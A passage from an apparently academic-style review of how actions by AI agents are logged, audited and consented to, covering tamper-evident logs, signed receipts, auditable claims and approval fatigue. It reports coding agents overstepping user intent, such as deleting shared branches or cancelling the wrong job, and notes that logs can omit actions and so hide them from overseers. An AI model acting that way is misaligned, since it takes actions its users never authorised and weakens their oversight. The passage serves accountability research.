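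| Separate signing device | Each call that needs its signature, and the grant behind it | Local actions, and whether the service carried out the request | It can sign for actions outside the grant. If it stops, so do the calls that need it, and a gap appears in its log |

A gateway is the easiest to install because it needs no outside cooperation. The one in Microsoft's *Securing MCP* keeps an append-only, hash-chained log of every tool call that goes through it. But the operator usually runs the gateway, so the firm and its vendor could still disagree about whether the log is genuine.

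The harness and gateway may also be less separate than they appear. *AEGIS* (Yuan, Su and Zhao, 2026) describes the program introduced in section 1. Part of it runs inside the agent's own software, where it intercepts the model's requests and passes them to the gateway. Yuan, Su and Zhao state that it offers no defence against calls made outside the software it instruments. Dai and colleagues closed this route by confining each run to a network whose only exit was the logging proxy, and no outside connection succeeded in any of the 84 runs.

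Even then, the gateway may crash or restart and leave a call unlogged. *Mandato* (2026) proposes to interrupt its gateway deliberately and compare the calls that reach the tools with the entries in the log. Any call without an entry would count as a defect. So far this is a plan with no results.

The authorization server is the natural source for a record of the grant, but a poor one for a record of the agent's actions. *Bounded Agents* (Muruaga, 2026) notes that OAuth and its extensions set a client's permissions when a token is issued, without regard to what the agent does afterward. A server that issued a general token on 1 September has no record of whether the agent then placed three orders or thirty. If the agent has to request a new token for each transaction, as some of the designs in section 2 require, the server can record the supplier and the amount for every order it approves,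 but not whether the agent went on to place it.

#### Receipts from the service that receives the call

Alder is better placed to confirm that an order arrived. *Notarized Agents* (Figuera, 2026) proposes that each service an agent calls sign a receipt with its own key. In the proposed protocol, Sello, the service checks the agent's token, carries out or refuses the request, and records the type of action, the result, the time, and hashes of the input and output. It encrypts this receipt so that only the agent's owner can read it, signs it, and sends it to a public transparency log. The owner later searches the log for receipts that match the token. Neither the harness nor its vendor has Alder's key, so neither can forge a receipt from Alder.

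Figuera also deals with stolen keys. A thief with Alder's key can sign a receipt and put last month's date on it, but cannot change the time the log accepted it. Owners therefore use the log's time to decide whether a receipt came before or after the service revoked its key.

The scheme has several weaknesses, most of which Figuera lists himself:

- If the agent calls a service that issues no receipts, or edits a file on its own machine, the owner finds nothing in the log and cannot tell this from inactivity.
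- A service that colludes with the operator can sign a receipt for something that never happened. The owner may notice if other services should have taken part and have no matching receipts.
- A service can sign the same event twice. Owners can discard copies with the same details and the same time to the second, but not those with different times.
- A log operator can return ten genuine receipts when there are twenty. To rule this out, the owner has to download the whole log, query several logs, or use one that signs a statement that its answer is complete.

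The largest obstacle is adoption, which Figuera puts at zero in 2026. Services have little reason to do extra work for their customers' auditors. They may also not be neutral witnesses. If the firm says it ordered 40 boxes and Alder shipped 80, Alder is a party to the dispute. A receipt still helps, because Alder cannot later deny what it signed.

Figuera compares Sello with seven other receipt projects and counts none of them as signed by the receiver. Most rely on a signer on the operator's side, such as the agent platform or a gateway. This classification seems slightly harsh on Signet, since Figuera describes its tool server as signing responses with its own key.

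#### A separate signing device

*Agent Authenticator* (Ganesan, 2026) proposes that the second writer be a program that runs alongside the agent but outside its control. This program, the authenticator, holds its keys in secure hardware, such as the security chip in a laptop or a protected enclave in a cloud server. The office manager signs a mandate, Ganesan's word for a grant, with the same kind of passkey people use to log in to websites. When the agent needs to authenticate to a service, the authenticator checks the action against the mandate and either signs the request or refuses. If the mandate marks the action as risky, the authenticator first asks the manager for approval.

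In either case it writes an entry recording the agent, the mandate, the action, the target and the decision. It signs entries with a key that the agent never holds, and chains them together. Each signed request also carries the latest fingerprint in the chain, so every service the agent contacts receives evidence about the log. If someone later removed the entry for 17 September, the fingerprint that Alder received in the next request would no longer fit the chain.

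This is the most useful of the four for establishing authority, because the same signature covers the action and a hash of the mandate behind it. The firm learns less about the result, because the log ends with the decision to sign. Actions that need no credential, such as edits to local files, enter the log only if the harness reports them, and the authenticator labels those entries as reported by the harness. An administrator can switch the authenticator off. It sends a signed signal at regular intervals while it runs, so a gap would reveal the interruption but not what the agent did during it.

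Ganesan has not built a full version, so there are no measurements of its speed or of how people use it. The weakest part is probably the check on which program is requesting a signature. Secure hardware stops anyone from copying the keys, but on most desktop computers it cannot identify the program requesting their use. Software does that instead, and someone with administrator rights can defeat the software check.

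The firm would learn most from combining this device with receipts from Alder. The device would show that the manager's grant covered an order for 180 euros, and Alder's receipt would show that such an order arrived. If the device and Alder both hashed the order in the same standard form, anyone could match the two entries, and the vendor could not alter either alone.

### Recording the action before it runs

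If the second writer waits until after an action to record it, a gateway crash just after the order goes out leaves the firm with no record of that order. A dishonest writer can also wait for the result before deciding what to record. Some designs therefore write the entry first. The gateway or signing device checks the proposed order against the grant, signs an entry and saves it where a crash will not erase it. Only then does it release the order. It adds the outcome when Alder replies. If an entry has no outcome, the order may have gone out, and an investigator can ask Alder whether it did.

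Muruaga requires infrastructure outside the model to produce evidence for every action it admits, and to deny the action otherwise. The agent therefore stops whenever the evidence store is unavailable, which seems right for payments but may be too strict for calendar lookups. The design also assumes that nobody has compromised the store. *Authenticated Workflows* (2026) instead writes its audit log in the background, which saves time, but a crash can destroy entries for actions that have already happened.

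Nian and colleagues report a median delay of 8.3 milliseconds for Aegis, a figure that comes from a test Yuan and colleagues ran on a local installation. One call in twenty took more than 14.7 milliseconds, and one in a hundred took more than 23.1. Yuan and colleagues list extracting the arguments, the round trip to the gateway, the risk scan and the policy check as parts of the measurement. They do not list signing or saving the entry, so the 8.3 milliseconds may leave out some of the time that recording takes.

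The cryptography probably adds little delay. *Authenticated Workflows* reports about 0.1 milliseconds for a signature and less than 0.015 milliseconds for an update to the hash chain. In *Proof of Execution* (2026), the policy decision and the sealed record together add about 2.7 milliseconds, of which sealing takes 0.8. Compared with calling the tools directly, this lengthened a minimal task by 65.9 per cent and batches of concurrent work by 4.4 per cent. The delay is negligible next to the time a language model takes, but it can noticeably slow a very quick tool call.

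Waiting for a receipt from an outside transparency log takes longer than writing a local entry. *Authenticated Workflows* estimates the delay for remote calls at 50 to 500 milliseconds, and a harness that waited for a receipt before each action would add roughly that delay every time. Figuera measured about 0.45 milliseconds to create a receipt, but he used a simulated log on the same computer, and he recommends that services send receipts to the real log in the background. A firm could reasonably wait for the outside receipt before a large payment and accept a local entry for everything else.

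### Privacy and the second copy

The second writer makes the record more trustworthy by keeping its own copy of what the agent did, but that copy may contain customers' names, medical details or trade secrets. An attacker who cannot get into the firm's systems may find the second writer's easier to get into. The firm can limit the exposure by deleting the copy early, subject to any legal retention period. The copy also takes up storage. In tests by Dai and colleagues, the ledger had to be at least 1.08 times the size of the records it checked. The stored ledger was actually 2.78 times their size, because two harnesses rewrote their whole file at every step and the researchers kept each version.

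Employees may object as well. Shi and DiFranzo (2026) warn in *When Agents Act Unwatched* that a full trace can expose sensitive data. They cite research by Chappidi and colleagues in which record-keeping for accountability led to worries about surveillance and to resistance. An office agent's log also partly records what the office manager asked for and when. Nian and colleagues sensibly treat privacy as a constraint on how an auditor may collect and keep evidence, but this leaves open how much evidence to give up for privacy.

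The simplest response is to record less. To check the September orders against the grant, an auditor needs the supplier, amount, time and grant version, but not the model's reasoning or the rest of the conversation. But a ledger with only these fields cannot support the kind of comparison in *Hearsay*, which requires a full log of the traffic between harness and model.

The second writer can also store hashes in place of confidential details, but a hash hides a value only if the value is hard to guess. Under a limit of 200 euros there are only 20,000 possible amounts in whole cents, and a computer can hash all of them in a fraction of a second to find the match. The software should hash each value together with a long random number. The firm has to keep that number with the original, because the hash is useless as evidence if either one is lost.

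Sello combines hashes with encryption. The issuer signs the agent's access token, which contains the owner's public key, so a compromised agent cannot substitute its own key. The service encrypts the receipt with the owner's key before sending it to the log, so the log's operator can store the receipt but not read it.

Anyone who reads the log can still see which service signed each receipt and which receipts came from the same token. An observer might not learn what the firm bought from Alder, but could count the orders. If the service were a clinic or a law firm, even repeated contact could be sensitive. Ganesan's authenticator has a related problem, because the hardware evidence it presents may let different services recognise the same device. It reduces this risk by sending only a general security level, which Ganesan considers a partial fix.

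Encrypting receipts to the owner also limits who can use them as evidence. If the owner loses the private key, every earlier receipt becomes unreadable, and the first version of Sello has no way to recover it. Even if the key is safe, a customer whose details the agent emailed to a stranger cannot open the receipt without the owner's help. Shi and DiFranzo suggest giving each group its own view of the same record, linked by a shared identifier for the action. The customer would see the action that concerned them, the authority claimed for it, the organisation responsible and how to ask for a correction, while an auditor would also see the permissions and the policy version.

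## What can an auditor prove from the records?

An auditor can prove little from even a trustworthy record without a definite claim to check against it. Operators tend to describe their agents in general terms, such as "a person approves every external email" or "all actions are logged". *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) explains how to turn such a statement into one that an auditor can test, and proves some limits on what the test can show. The method extends the work of Nian and colleagues, who judged single actions, to claims about many actions at once.

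### Fixing the claim first

A claim is auditable, in Zhao's sense, when its author has fixed four things before anyone looks at the records:

- the policy, including its version
- the actions and the period that the claim covers
- the records needed to settle it, which the auditor must be able to obtain, and who writes each one
- the decision rule, which links the evidence to a verdict

The claim "Our agent is safe" fails on all four. The order matters because an operator who already knew what was in the logs could pick a month without incidents or reinterpret the policy to fit them.

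The paper's example is a constructed case, and no agent was run. A firm's document agent reads one folder of files, summarises them and emails documents. The firm says that a person approves every external email. The auditable version of this claim is that every email with an attachment that the agent sent outside the firm in March 2026 complied with version 3 of a policy called P-7. Under P-7, each such email needs an authorization-server grant that names the recipient and the attachment's hash, and a signed-in person must approve the grant before the email is sent. One grant may list several documents for the same recipient, so a person can approve them together.

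Three records are relevant to the claim. The agent writes its own log, the authorization server logs the grants, and a mail gateway logs the deliveries. Every external email must pass through this gateway.

The new claim is narrower than the old one because it leaves out emails without attachments. The agent could paste a confidential paragraph into the body of such an email and the claim would still hold. Fixing the policy in advance stops the firm from changing it later, but not from choosing a weak one. Zhao adapts the method from professional assurance work, where practitioners must decide whether the criteria are suitable before they accept an engagement. A customer who receives an auditable claim should also check whether its criteria are suitable.

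### Five states of evidence

An auditor checking a claim that an agent's emails followed a policy can reach one of three verdicts. The claim is contradicted if the records prove that at least one email within its scope broke the policy. It is supported if the records can be shown to include every such email and each one complied. Otherwise it is undecidable, and the auditor names the missing record. If an email broke the policy because something was absent, such as a grant of authority, the auditor can prove the violation only if the log that should contain the grant is complete for the relevant period.

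Zhao applies these verdicts to five states of evidence. The user in the case is called Alvarez.

| State | What the auditor has | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| A | The agent's configuration, which lets it email any domain and includes an approval step | Claim undecidable, because a configuration contains no emails |
| B | Email tx-19: the server logged Alvarez's approval of the recipient and file at 10:02:11, and the gateway logged a matching delivery at 10:02:15 | This email complied; the rest of March remains to be checked |
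| C | Email tx-23: a click by Alvarez in the agent's chat window, a delivery at the gateway, and no grant in a complete server log | This email broke P-7; claim contradicted |
| D | Email tx-31: no grant named in the agent's log, and no server log for that hour | This email undecidable |
| E | A fourth email in the gateway's log, with no grant and no entry in the agent's signed log | This email undecidable |

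Nobody can find a grant for tx-23 or tx-31, but only tx-23 contradicts the claim. The server's log for tx-23 is complete, so if Alvarez had approved a grant, it would be there. For tx-31, the server lost an hour of its log in a storage migration. Alvarez may have approved the email in that hour, or nobody may have approved it. An auditor who reported tx-31 as a violation would be treating the missing record as proof that nobody approved the email. The lost log is still a failure, and the auditor should report it separately.

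The server's log needs to be complete only up to the moment tx-23 went out on 6 March, because a grant must come before the email. But it must reach back to the earliest time anyone could have approved that attachment, which can be long before the email if the grant is a standing one. If an order in September could rest on a grant from January, one lost hour in January may leave the September order undecidable.

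The records don't show whether the agent sent the fourth email in State E, which also looks like a violation. The gateway recorded only the email account, and a person may have used the same account. For tx-23, the agent's own log shows who sent it. If the operator had deleted that entry, tx-23 would look just like the fourth email, and the verdict on the claim would change from contradicted to undecidable. An operator can therefore benefit from a bad log, so a customer should not read "undecidable" as a sign that no violation occurred. One remedy in the case is for the gateway to record which program sent each email.

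### Why a grant is better evidence than a click

The chat window that recorded Alvarez's click is part of the software under audit. A bug could log a click that never happened or attach a real click to the wrong email. The authorization server issues the grant after Alvarez signs in there, and the team that runs the agent cannot create one. The grant also names the recipient and the file. The agent's log lists the same details beside the click, but no independent record shows that Alvarez saw them before clicking.

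Kasselman and colleagues do not accept a click alone as authorization either (section 2). Their IETF draft, *AI-Auth* (June 2026 version), leaves each organisation to write its own policy, so the rule that every external email with an attachment needs a grant comes from policy P-7.

The verdict on tx-23 is also limited, because it establishes only that the email broke P-7. Alvarez may well have read the email and wanted it sent, which would make the firm's original statement, that a person approves every external email, true of tx-23 in the everyday sense. An auditor cannot confirm or rule this out from the records, so tx-23 contradicts the auditable claim but leaves the original statement open. That seems fair, since P-7 was the agreed test, but anyone who reports the verdict should quote the policy with it.

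### Two histories that leave the same log

Zhao's proofs rest on the fact that an auditor who reads only the agent's log has to give the same verdict on any two histories that produce the same log. Suppose that in March the agent sends two emails, *a* and *b*, both with valid grants. In an alternative history, it also sends *c* without a grant and leaves *c* out of the log, so the log is identical in both histories. "Supported" would be wrong if the agent sent *c*, and "contradicted" would be wrong if it did not. A sound rule never returns either of these verdicts wrongly, so here it can return only "undecidable".

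The same reasoning applies whenever two possible histories leave the same records but the claim is true in only one of them. It leads to three conditions that the evidence must meet to support a claim.

**Coverage.** An auditor can support the claim that an agent sent no forbidden email only if sending one would have changed an independent record that the auditor reads. The usual solution is a log kept at a point every email must pass through, such as the gateway. The auditor checks that every email in either this log or the agent's log also appears in the other, as the program in *Hearsay* did with its ledger.

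An independent record must cover every argument that the policy requires a person to approve. Suppose the server had logged only that Alvarez approved "an email to the outside lawyer", without the attachment's hash. The log would be the same whether Alvarez approved the file that the agent sent or approved a harmless summary and the agent attached something else, so an auditor couldn't tell which happened.

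Signatures and hash chains can show that a log's entries are unaltered, but not that the agent recorded every action (section 3). If the agent sent *c* without recording it, the entries for *a* and *b* would still verify, and an outside copy of the log's fingerprints would not reveal the omission.

Meeting these conditions does not guarantee support. For instance, even a perfect gateway log is not enough if the agent can send mail without going through the gateway.

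### One exception is enough to refute a claim

A single email can contradict the March claim, however many other records are missing, if the auditor can show that the email was within the claim's scope and that the grant log is complete. To support the claim, the auditor needs an independent record that would have revealed any violation, and must find that every email complied.

This is a demanding standard. If the agent sent 200 emails and the auditor matched 199 of them to grants, one lost record would leave the claim undecidable. Zhao leaves out sampling and materiality, which professional auditors use to decide how many items to check and how much error matters. If a firm instead claimed that at least 99 per cent of the emails complied, the 199 matches would support the claim whether or not the last email complied. The auditor would still need the gateway's log to know that the agent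 sent 200.

The asymmetry is also useful for spending limits, which several orders can exceed together even if none does alone. Suppose the architecture firm from section 2 claims that its purchasing agent spent no more than 600 euros in September, and an incomplete log contains four genuine orders of 180 euros each. They total 720 euros, and any missing orders would only raise the total, so the claim is false. If cancelled orders do not count towards the limit, the auditor also needs a complete record of cancellations to disprove the claim. To support the claim, the auditor would have to show that the log contains every order.

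### What happens when one field is missing

Nian and colleagues prove that if a rule requires a field that is missing from every record that could bear on the rule, nobody can decide whether the agent complied. For example, if an email log omits the recipient, no number of entries in that format will let an auditor check whether the agent wrote only to the outside lawyer, sent anyone more than five messages a day, or kept client files from the press.

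The working-group draft that replaced the one by Kasselman and colleagues lists minimum audit fields. Zhao points out that these include the requested action but not its arguments, such as the recipient. A firm could therefore log every field on the list and still be unable to check P-7.

Nian and colleagues concede that their result is not deep. It follows almost directly from their definition, under which an auditor can decide whether a rule was followed only if all the fields the rule requires are available. The definition is arguably too strict. For example, a rule might allow the purchasing agent to order only from three named suppliers and to spend at most 200 euros an order. If the record omits the supplier but shows an order for 250 euros, the order broke the rule whoever the supplier was.

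An older method, described in *A Logical Method for Policy Enforcement over Evolving Audit Logs* (Garg, Jia and Datta, 2011), handles such cases better by marking each condition in a policy as true, false or unknown. If a policy requires two conditions, one false condition is enough to violate it, even if the other is unknown. The 250-euro order is therefore a violation. For an order of 180 euros, the price condition is true and the supplier condition stays unknown.

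Their program then returns the conditions it could not settle as a "residual policy", to be checked when more records arrive. For tx-31, the residual policy would be whether a person approved a suitable grant beforehand, which a backup of the server's log might answer. Garg and colleagues examined the 84 clauses of the American health-privacy rule that deal with sending information. They estimated that a program could settle every condition in 17 clauses and at least 80 per cent of the conditions in another 24. In the other 43, it would leave more of the conditions to people or later records.

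An investigator can sometimes infer a missing detail from other evidence, such as the text of an email, but Nian and colleagues note that later analysis cannot recover a field that left no trace.

### What if an independent writer is wrong?

The proofs depend on a model with several assumptions. In the model, the audited party is the agent and the team that runs it, and an independent writer is outside their control.

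- The audited party may leave actions out of its log, but never adds actions that did not happen.
- Independent writers accurately record what passes through them, and the audited party cannot alter or forge their records.
- When an independent writer records an approval from a signed-in account, the approval came from the account's holder.

The assumption that nobody invents entries is optimistic. *Record Sufficiency* (Brandes, 2026) cites a survey of 100 practitioners by Chappidi et al. in which some described colleagues falsifying records. If a harness might record emails that were never sent, an entry in its log does not prove that the agent sent one, and the auditor needs confirmation from the gateway. A finding of violation is less affected because a team has little reason to invent evidence against itself, although a bug could still create false entries.

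Errors by an independent writer can make either verdict wrong. If the server issued a grant for tx-23 but crashed before logging it, the email complied and the verdict "contradicted" is wrong. If the gateway failed to log a delivery, the auditor might wrongly find a claim supported. Someone using Alvarez's unlocked laptop could also produce a genuine grant that Alvarez never approved.

Once the model allows such errors, more histories fit the same records, so more claims become undecidable. If every writer could make any error, an auditor could prove nothing from the records. An auditor therefore has to name the writers whose accuracy the verdict depends on and test that accuracy where possible. A second copy of a record also helps. The server in the case issues each grant as a signed token, so the firm could answer the charge about tx-23 by producing a token that covered the email and showed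 a prior approval by Alvarez. The team that runs the agent could not have forged such a token. A stored token could also settle the status of tx-31 without the lost log.

Checking a record's form does not find these errors. Brandes introduced 164 single defects into copies of three invented decision records, then ran a program that checks each record against a fixed format. The program rejected every record with a required field deleted and accepted all the others. It also accepted a record whose claim, rule and limits were empty. Brandes planted these defects, so the result does not show how often real records contain them.

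Whether a record counts as independent also depends on who is relying on it. In the email case, the firm's identity team exports the grant log and its IT department exports the delivery log. This may satisfy an internal auditor checking the team that runs the agent. But a client whose files went to the press may reasonably regard the whole firm as the audited party, and for that client none of the three records is independent.

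Zhao has not yet tested the method. In the proposed test, the researchers would plant known violations, delete fields or whole records, and re-sign the shortened log. They would then count correct verdicts, correct findings of "undecidable" and false accusations. Until someone runs this test, nobody will know how consistently auditors would apply the rules to real logs.

### What no record settles

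An auditor can use the records for tx-19, which are as good as any in the case, to prove that someone who was signed in as Alvarez approved a particular recipient and file. The auditor can't tell from them whether Alvarez opened the file, noticed what was in it, or approved out of habit. Section 5 discusses whether such an approval amounts to meaningful consent.

Garg and colleagues call such conditions subjective. In one of their examples, an American hospital may give a patient's information to the police if it believes the patient's death was suspicious. Their program leaves the belief unknown until a person supplies an answer. An auditor can likewise ask Alvarez, but Alvarez may be answering months later and with a reason to give a favourable account. Brandes observes that when an explanation is written after a decision, a reader cannot tell whether it is accurate or a rationalisation.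 A short note made at the time of approval would be better evidence, though it would show only what Alvarez wrote.

A verdict also does not establish who is legally responsible. "Contradicted" means that an email broke P-7, the firm's own policy, not that anyone broke the law or owes compensation. Nian and colleagues treat responsibility as a separate part of an audit, because a log can show which component acted without showing who caused it to act.

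Even a complete chain of delegation (section 2) would identify everyone involved but would not show how to divide the blame among them. For tx-23, Alvarez may have clicked without reading. The team that runs the agent let it send an email based on that click, and the IT department ran a gateway that did not check for a grant. A court would have to weigh their duties under contracts and laws that appear in none of the three logs.

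## Can a record take the place of consent given beforehand?

Policy P-7 in section 4 requires a person to approve each attachment before the document agent emails it. The firm could instead let the agent send anything its permissions allow and have someone read the mail gateway's log every Friday. Alvarez would get fewer interruptions, and the firm would still learn about bad emails, though sometimes days late.

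Whether that is a fair exchange depends on how the firm uses the record. The firm may use it to prove that Alvarez approved an email, as it did for tx-19, or to show that an email stayed within what Alvarez had approved. Both uses depend on consent already given, so neither can replace it. The record is an alternative to asking first only when the firm uses it to review actions that nobody approved individually. Even then, someone has usually given a standing grant, and it matters how much that person agreed to.

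### How a broad grant covers an action nobody foresaw

The architecture firm's agent may buy office supplies from Alder for up to 200 euros an order. Suppose the firm decides in October to scrap its old printer, and the next day the agent orders 190 euros' worth of toner for it. The order meets every condition of the grant. The office manager would have refused the order, but wrote the grant before anyone planned to scrap the printer.

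Kaul, Lan and Gupta (2026), in *Behavioral Governance for Autonomous AI Agents*, call this a behavioural governance failure. It occurs when an action *α* passes the service's access check *R* but lies outside *I*, the set of actions the owner intends:

*R*(*α*) = valid and *α* ∉ *I*

One of their examples is an agent that may issue refunds up to a fixed amount. A refund below the limit passes the access check, even if the company wanted a manager to review refunds of that kind or had suspended refunds for the season. They propose that the owner sign a second document stating such expectations, and that software check each action against both the grant and this document. For an agent that runs for months, the software would use the current version of the document. The document would stop the toner order only if the manager had remembered to update it, because nobody can write down the whole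 of *I* in advance.

Vague instructions cause the same problem. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives examples adapted from the company's log of incidents with its coding agent, Claude Code. One user asked the agent to "clean up old branches" (separate lines of work on the same code). The agent listed the branches on the shared server, picked those whose names matched a pattern and issued a command to delete them, although the user may have meant only the copies on their own machine. Another user said "cancel my job", and the agent tried to delete the job with the most similar name, which could have belonged to someone else.

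Users also write very broad grants to avoid being asked for approval. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), 49.5 per cent of people who actively used the command-line version in June 2026 had written a rule that lets some shell commands run without a prompt. Anthropic puts rules that allow any command at 5 per cent, and rules that allow any program in a language such as Python at another 43 per cent. The second kind is nearly as broad as the first, since a user who allows any Python program in order to run a test script also permits the agent to delete files, send data, start other programs or erase a database.

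People often consent to a class of actions without picturing each one. An employer who gives someone a company card accepts that some purchases will be foolish. The manager likewise accepted the risk of a bad order, and capped it at 200 euros. The user with the Python rule set no cap and probably never considered what the worst program could do. The grant formally covers both the toner order and the erasure of the database, but the manager's consent is much more credible than the user's.

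### The case for acting first

Security systems usually consider the harm that access can do and ignore the harm of refusing it. In *Enforcing Well-formed and Partially-formed Transactions for Unix*, Povey (1999) uses this point to argue for what he calls optimistic access control. He imagines an employee with a deadline who arrives early and finds that someone has changed the printer's configuration. The employee could fix it but lacks permission, and the administrator cannot be found.

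Povey divides actions into three kinds. The rules allow legitimate actions and forbid dangerous ones, while questionable actions may be reasonable but need privileges the user does not normally have. A conventional system refuses questionable actions, whereas an optimistic system permits and logs them so that an administrator can later accept or reverse each one. For example, an employee who needs a document printed could repair the printer's configuration, and the administrator could restore the old configuration if the repair was a bad idea.

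He gave a more serious example at a workshop that September, which Zurko reports in *New Security Paradigms Workshop (NSPW '99)*. On a stormy night, the only bridge to a hospital is down, and the night staff need information they cannot normally open. A traditional security system denies them access, and a patient dies. The system cannot make an exception because it has no information about the storm or the bridge.

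Emergency access of this kind is called "break-the-glass", after the glass cover on a fire alarm. A staff member overrides the refusal, and the system records who did it so that the override can be reviewed later. Peisert and Bishop (2010) write in *Dynamic, Flexible, and Optimistic Access Control* that too little access in effect denies service to people trying to do their jobs, while too much invites breaches. They extend existing break-the-glass techniques because they think those techniques leave gaps.

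Povey assumes that users generally behave well, that they seldom need to take questionable actions, and that an administrator can repair the damage. He therefore allows a program to run under the optimistic rules only if it comes with a compensating step that returns the data to a valid state. The system must write that step to an append-only log, together with everything needed to reconstruct the action. He considers the approach unsuitable for accounting and financial systems, where the risk of fraud outweighs the benefit, and better suited to urgent, collaborative work such as health care.

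The hospital example fits these requirements less well than the printer example, because an administrator can restore a configuration file but cannot make a nurse forget a patient's diagnosis. The main argument for letting the night staff in is that a patient may die if they are refused access.

In *GoEx*, Patil, Zhang and colleagues (2024) applied a similar idea to language models early in the development of agents, when people mostly checked a model's code or proposed action before running it. They argued that code is hard to understand and that a person can often judge the result of an action more easily than the proposal. They called checking the result afterwards "post-facto validation" and built software to support it. For example, before an agent deletes an email, the software can save a local copy so that the user can restore the email after seeing what the agent did.

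Some actions cannot be undone. In the paper's running example, a user asks an assistant to send an important email to the user's boss, and it sends a sensitive one to the wrong person. For such cases the paper proposes "damage confinement", which means limiting in advance how much harm the agent can do. The user might let it read email but not send any. The paper suggests that someone may tolerate a pizza going to the wrong address but not want the agent to deal with their bank.

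GoEx therefore still relies on a prior decision when an action can't be undone. The user no longer approves each step but decides which mistakes are tolerable. In Povey's design, the administrator similarly decides in advance which programs count as recoverable and who may use them. Neither proposal supports replacing all prior consent with a log.

Agents also only partly fit Povey's assumptions. His method assumes a large population of benign, cooperative users, so people at the workshop discussed at length whether it could work for hostile programs. An administrator can warn or discipline an employee who abuses the system. The firm can take away an agent's grant, but by then the agent may have repeated the same mistake hundreds of times.

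### Late detection, third parties and resignation

The most obvious objection is that a reviewer may find a mistake too late. Shi and DiFranzo write that a checkpoint after a payment, a sent message or a changed record "records consent too late". The user can still complain or ask for the money back, but can no longer prevent the action.

Even a successful reversal may not undo all the damage. Povey built a prototype, tudo, that saves the earlier state of files and can restore it after a session. He describes a user who loosens the permissions on the system's password file. The administrator can tighten them again but cannot be sure what the user did in the meantime, and the user may say the change was an accident. The same problem arises if an agent makes a client folder public for an hour. The firm can close the folder, but the log of the agent's actions does not show who copied the files.

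Third parties have a different complaint, because they never gave the agent any authority. Shi and DiFranzo give the example of a booking agent that cancels another passenger's travel. That passenger cannot read the log and may not know that an agent was involved. Asking the user first would not obtain the passenger's consent either, but it would give the user a chance to notice the problem and contact the passenger. Reviewing the log a week later does not give the passenger that protection, and may be useless if the plane has left.

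Shi and DiFranzo looked for protections of this kind in 63 public documents about agent systems, including 46 research papers. Of the 63, 40 clearly described the agent's access to tools and 37 clearly described some form of monitoring trace. Only 6 clearly described where checkpoints occur, 2 how to recover from a bad action, and 1 how someone could challenge an action. The researchers chose technically detailed documents and counted only what they disclosed. The systems may have other controls, but an affected outsider would struggle to find out about them.

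Finally, someone who accepts an action afterwards may not have wanted it. Suppose the agent orders 180 euros' worth of paper from Dorn, a supplier the manager never approved. By the time the manager reads the log, the boxes have arrived and a colleague has opened several. Sending the rest back would take an afternoon and cost 40 euros, so the manager clicks "accept". Refusing before the order would have cost nothing. The click shows that the manager preferred keeping the paper to returning it, but not that the firm wanted to buy it.

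### Ratification as consent given afterwards

The law has long had a way to accept an unauthorised action after the event. In the common law of agency, which deals with people who act for others, a principal can ratify a contract that someone made on the principal's behalf without authority. The law then generally treats the contract as if the authority had existed from the start. The details differ between countries, but the usual conditions are these:

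- The person who made the contract acted, or claimed to act, for the principal.
- The principal knows the material facts, or knowingly accepts the contract without finding them out.
- The principal accepts the whole transaction, including the unfavourable parts.
- The principal ratifies in time, before the other party withdraws or circumstances change so much that it would be unfair to bind that party.
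- Ratification does not take away rights that outsiders acquired in the meantime.

Software is generally not an agent in this legal sense, so a court would have to apply the rules by analogy, or apply them to the people and companies that deployed it. The rules are still a useful test of what a later approval can achieve.

If the manager tells Dorn that the firm accepts the order, the firm has to pay the delivery charge as well as the advertised price. The action record can give the manager the material facts before that decision. If it shows 40 boxes for 180 euros but omits a clause that renews the order every month, the manager has not knowingly accepted the renewals. A record that includes such terms makes the later consent more informed than a hurried click beforehand would have been.

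A principal can ratify an act reluctantly, and can do so by conduct, for instance by keeping and using the goods after learning what happened. The manager who gave in over the opened boxes may therefore have bound the firm to pay Dorn. That is a sensible result for Dorn, who delivered the paper in good faith, but such a ratification is poor evidence that the manager thinks the agent acted well.

For this reason, a ratification needs its own entry in the log. The entry should give the time of the decision, the facts the manager saw and whether the firm could still return the goods. The original entry should still show that the order fell outside the grant. If the software rewrote it as authorised, an auditor counting how often the agent exceeds its permissions would miss this case. Likewise, Alvarez could ratify the email in tx-23 (section 4) today, but P-7 required a grant before the email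 went out, so the claim about March would remain contradicted.

Accepting one order from Dorn also doesn't add Dorn to the list of suppliers. Software can easily make this mistake. Anthropic built a classifier model to decide whether to block each action Claude Code proposes. It found that when the classifier let a dangerous action through, the classifier had usually recognised the danger but misjudged whether the user's words covered the action. In some cases it relied on an earlier approval of a similar action. In others it took "clean up the PR" (a pull request, or proposed change to the code) as permission to overwrite the branch's history, which the user had never mentioned.

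Kaul and colleagues' system is stricter than agency law. A reviewer's approval can satisfy a requirement for review, but cannot make an action executable if the grant forbids it. The owner would have to change the grant before the agent could order from Dorn. This keeps the record simple, since no action begins as unauthorised and later becomes authorised. It does not help with orders that got past the checks, for which the firm still needs something like ratification.

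### How carefully do people approve?

Asking for consent first protects people only if they read the request. Claude Code originally asked its users before it ran commands or changed files. Anthropic reported in an earlier article that users accepted 93 per cent of these prompts, and by August 2026 it gave the figure as 97 per cent.

A high approval rate alone does not show that people are careless. If 97 per cent of the proposed commands were harmless, a perfectly attentive user would approve 97 per cent of them. The same product's users reject 39 per cent of the plans it submits for approval, which is more telling because it suggests that they object when the question is worth their time. But a plan also leaves more room for differences of taste than a single command does.

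To measure attention directly, Anthropic paid for a study of 1,053 professional testers recruited by an outside research vendor. The testers did coding tasks in an environment built for the study. They knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, which never ran, and recorded whether the tester approved it.

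Only 143 testers, or 13.6 per cent, refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17 per cent early in a session to about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts. People call this decline approval fatigue, and it supports Shi and DiFranzo's warning that constant approval leads to habit and superficial consent.

The classifier blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands, or 89 per cent, including 800 that the testers approved. The testers stopped only 6 that the classifier allowed, so a system that used both would have caught 943. Willison, a software developer who writes about AI, points out that the classifier would still have let 11 per cent of the dangerous commands through.

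The testers were not working on their own code and may have been less careful than someone with a real database to lose. Anthropic also commissioned the study and published it to explain why it was making the classifier the default. Even so, with a rate of 13.6 per cent, users could be several times more attentive in real work and still miss most dangerous commands.

Evidence from real use is harder to interpret. Anthropic examined sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged, all from accounts that had agreed to share their data. A model judged that 6.3 per cent of the flagged sessions with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4 per cent of those with the classifier. People chose which mode to use, so the two groups may have had different users and tasks.

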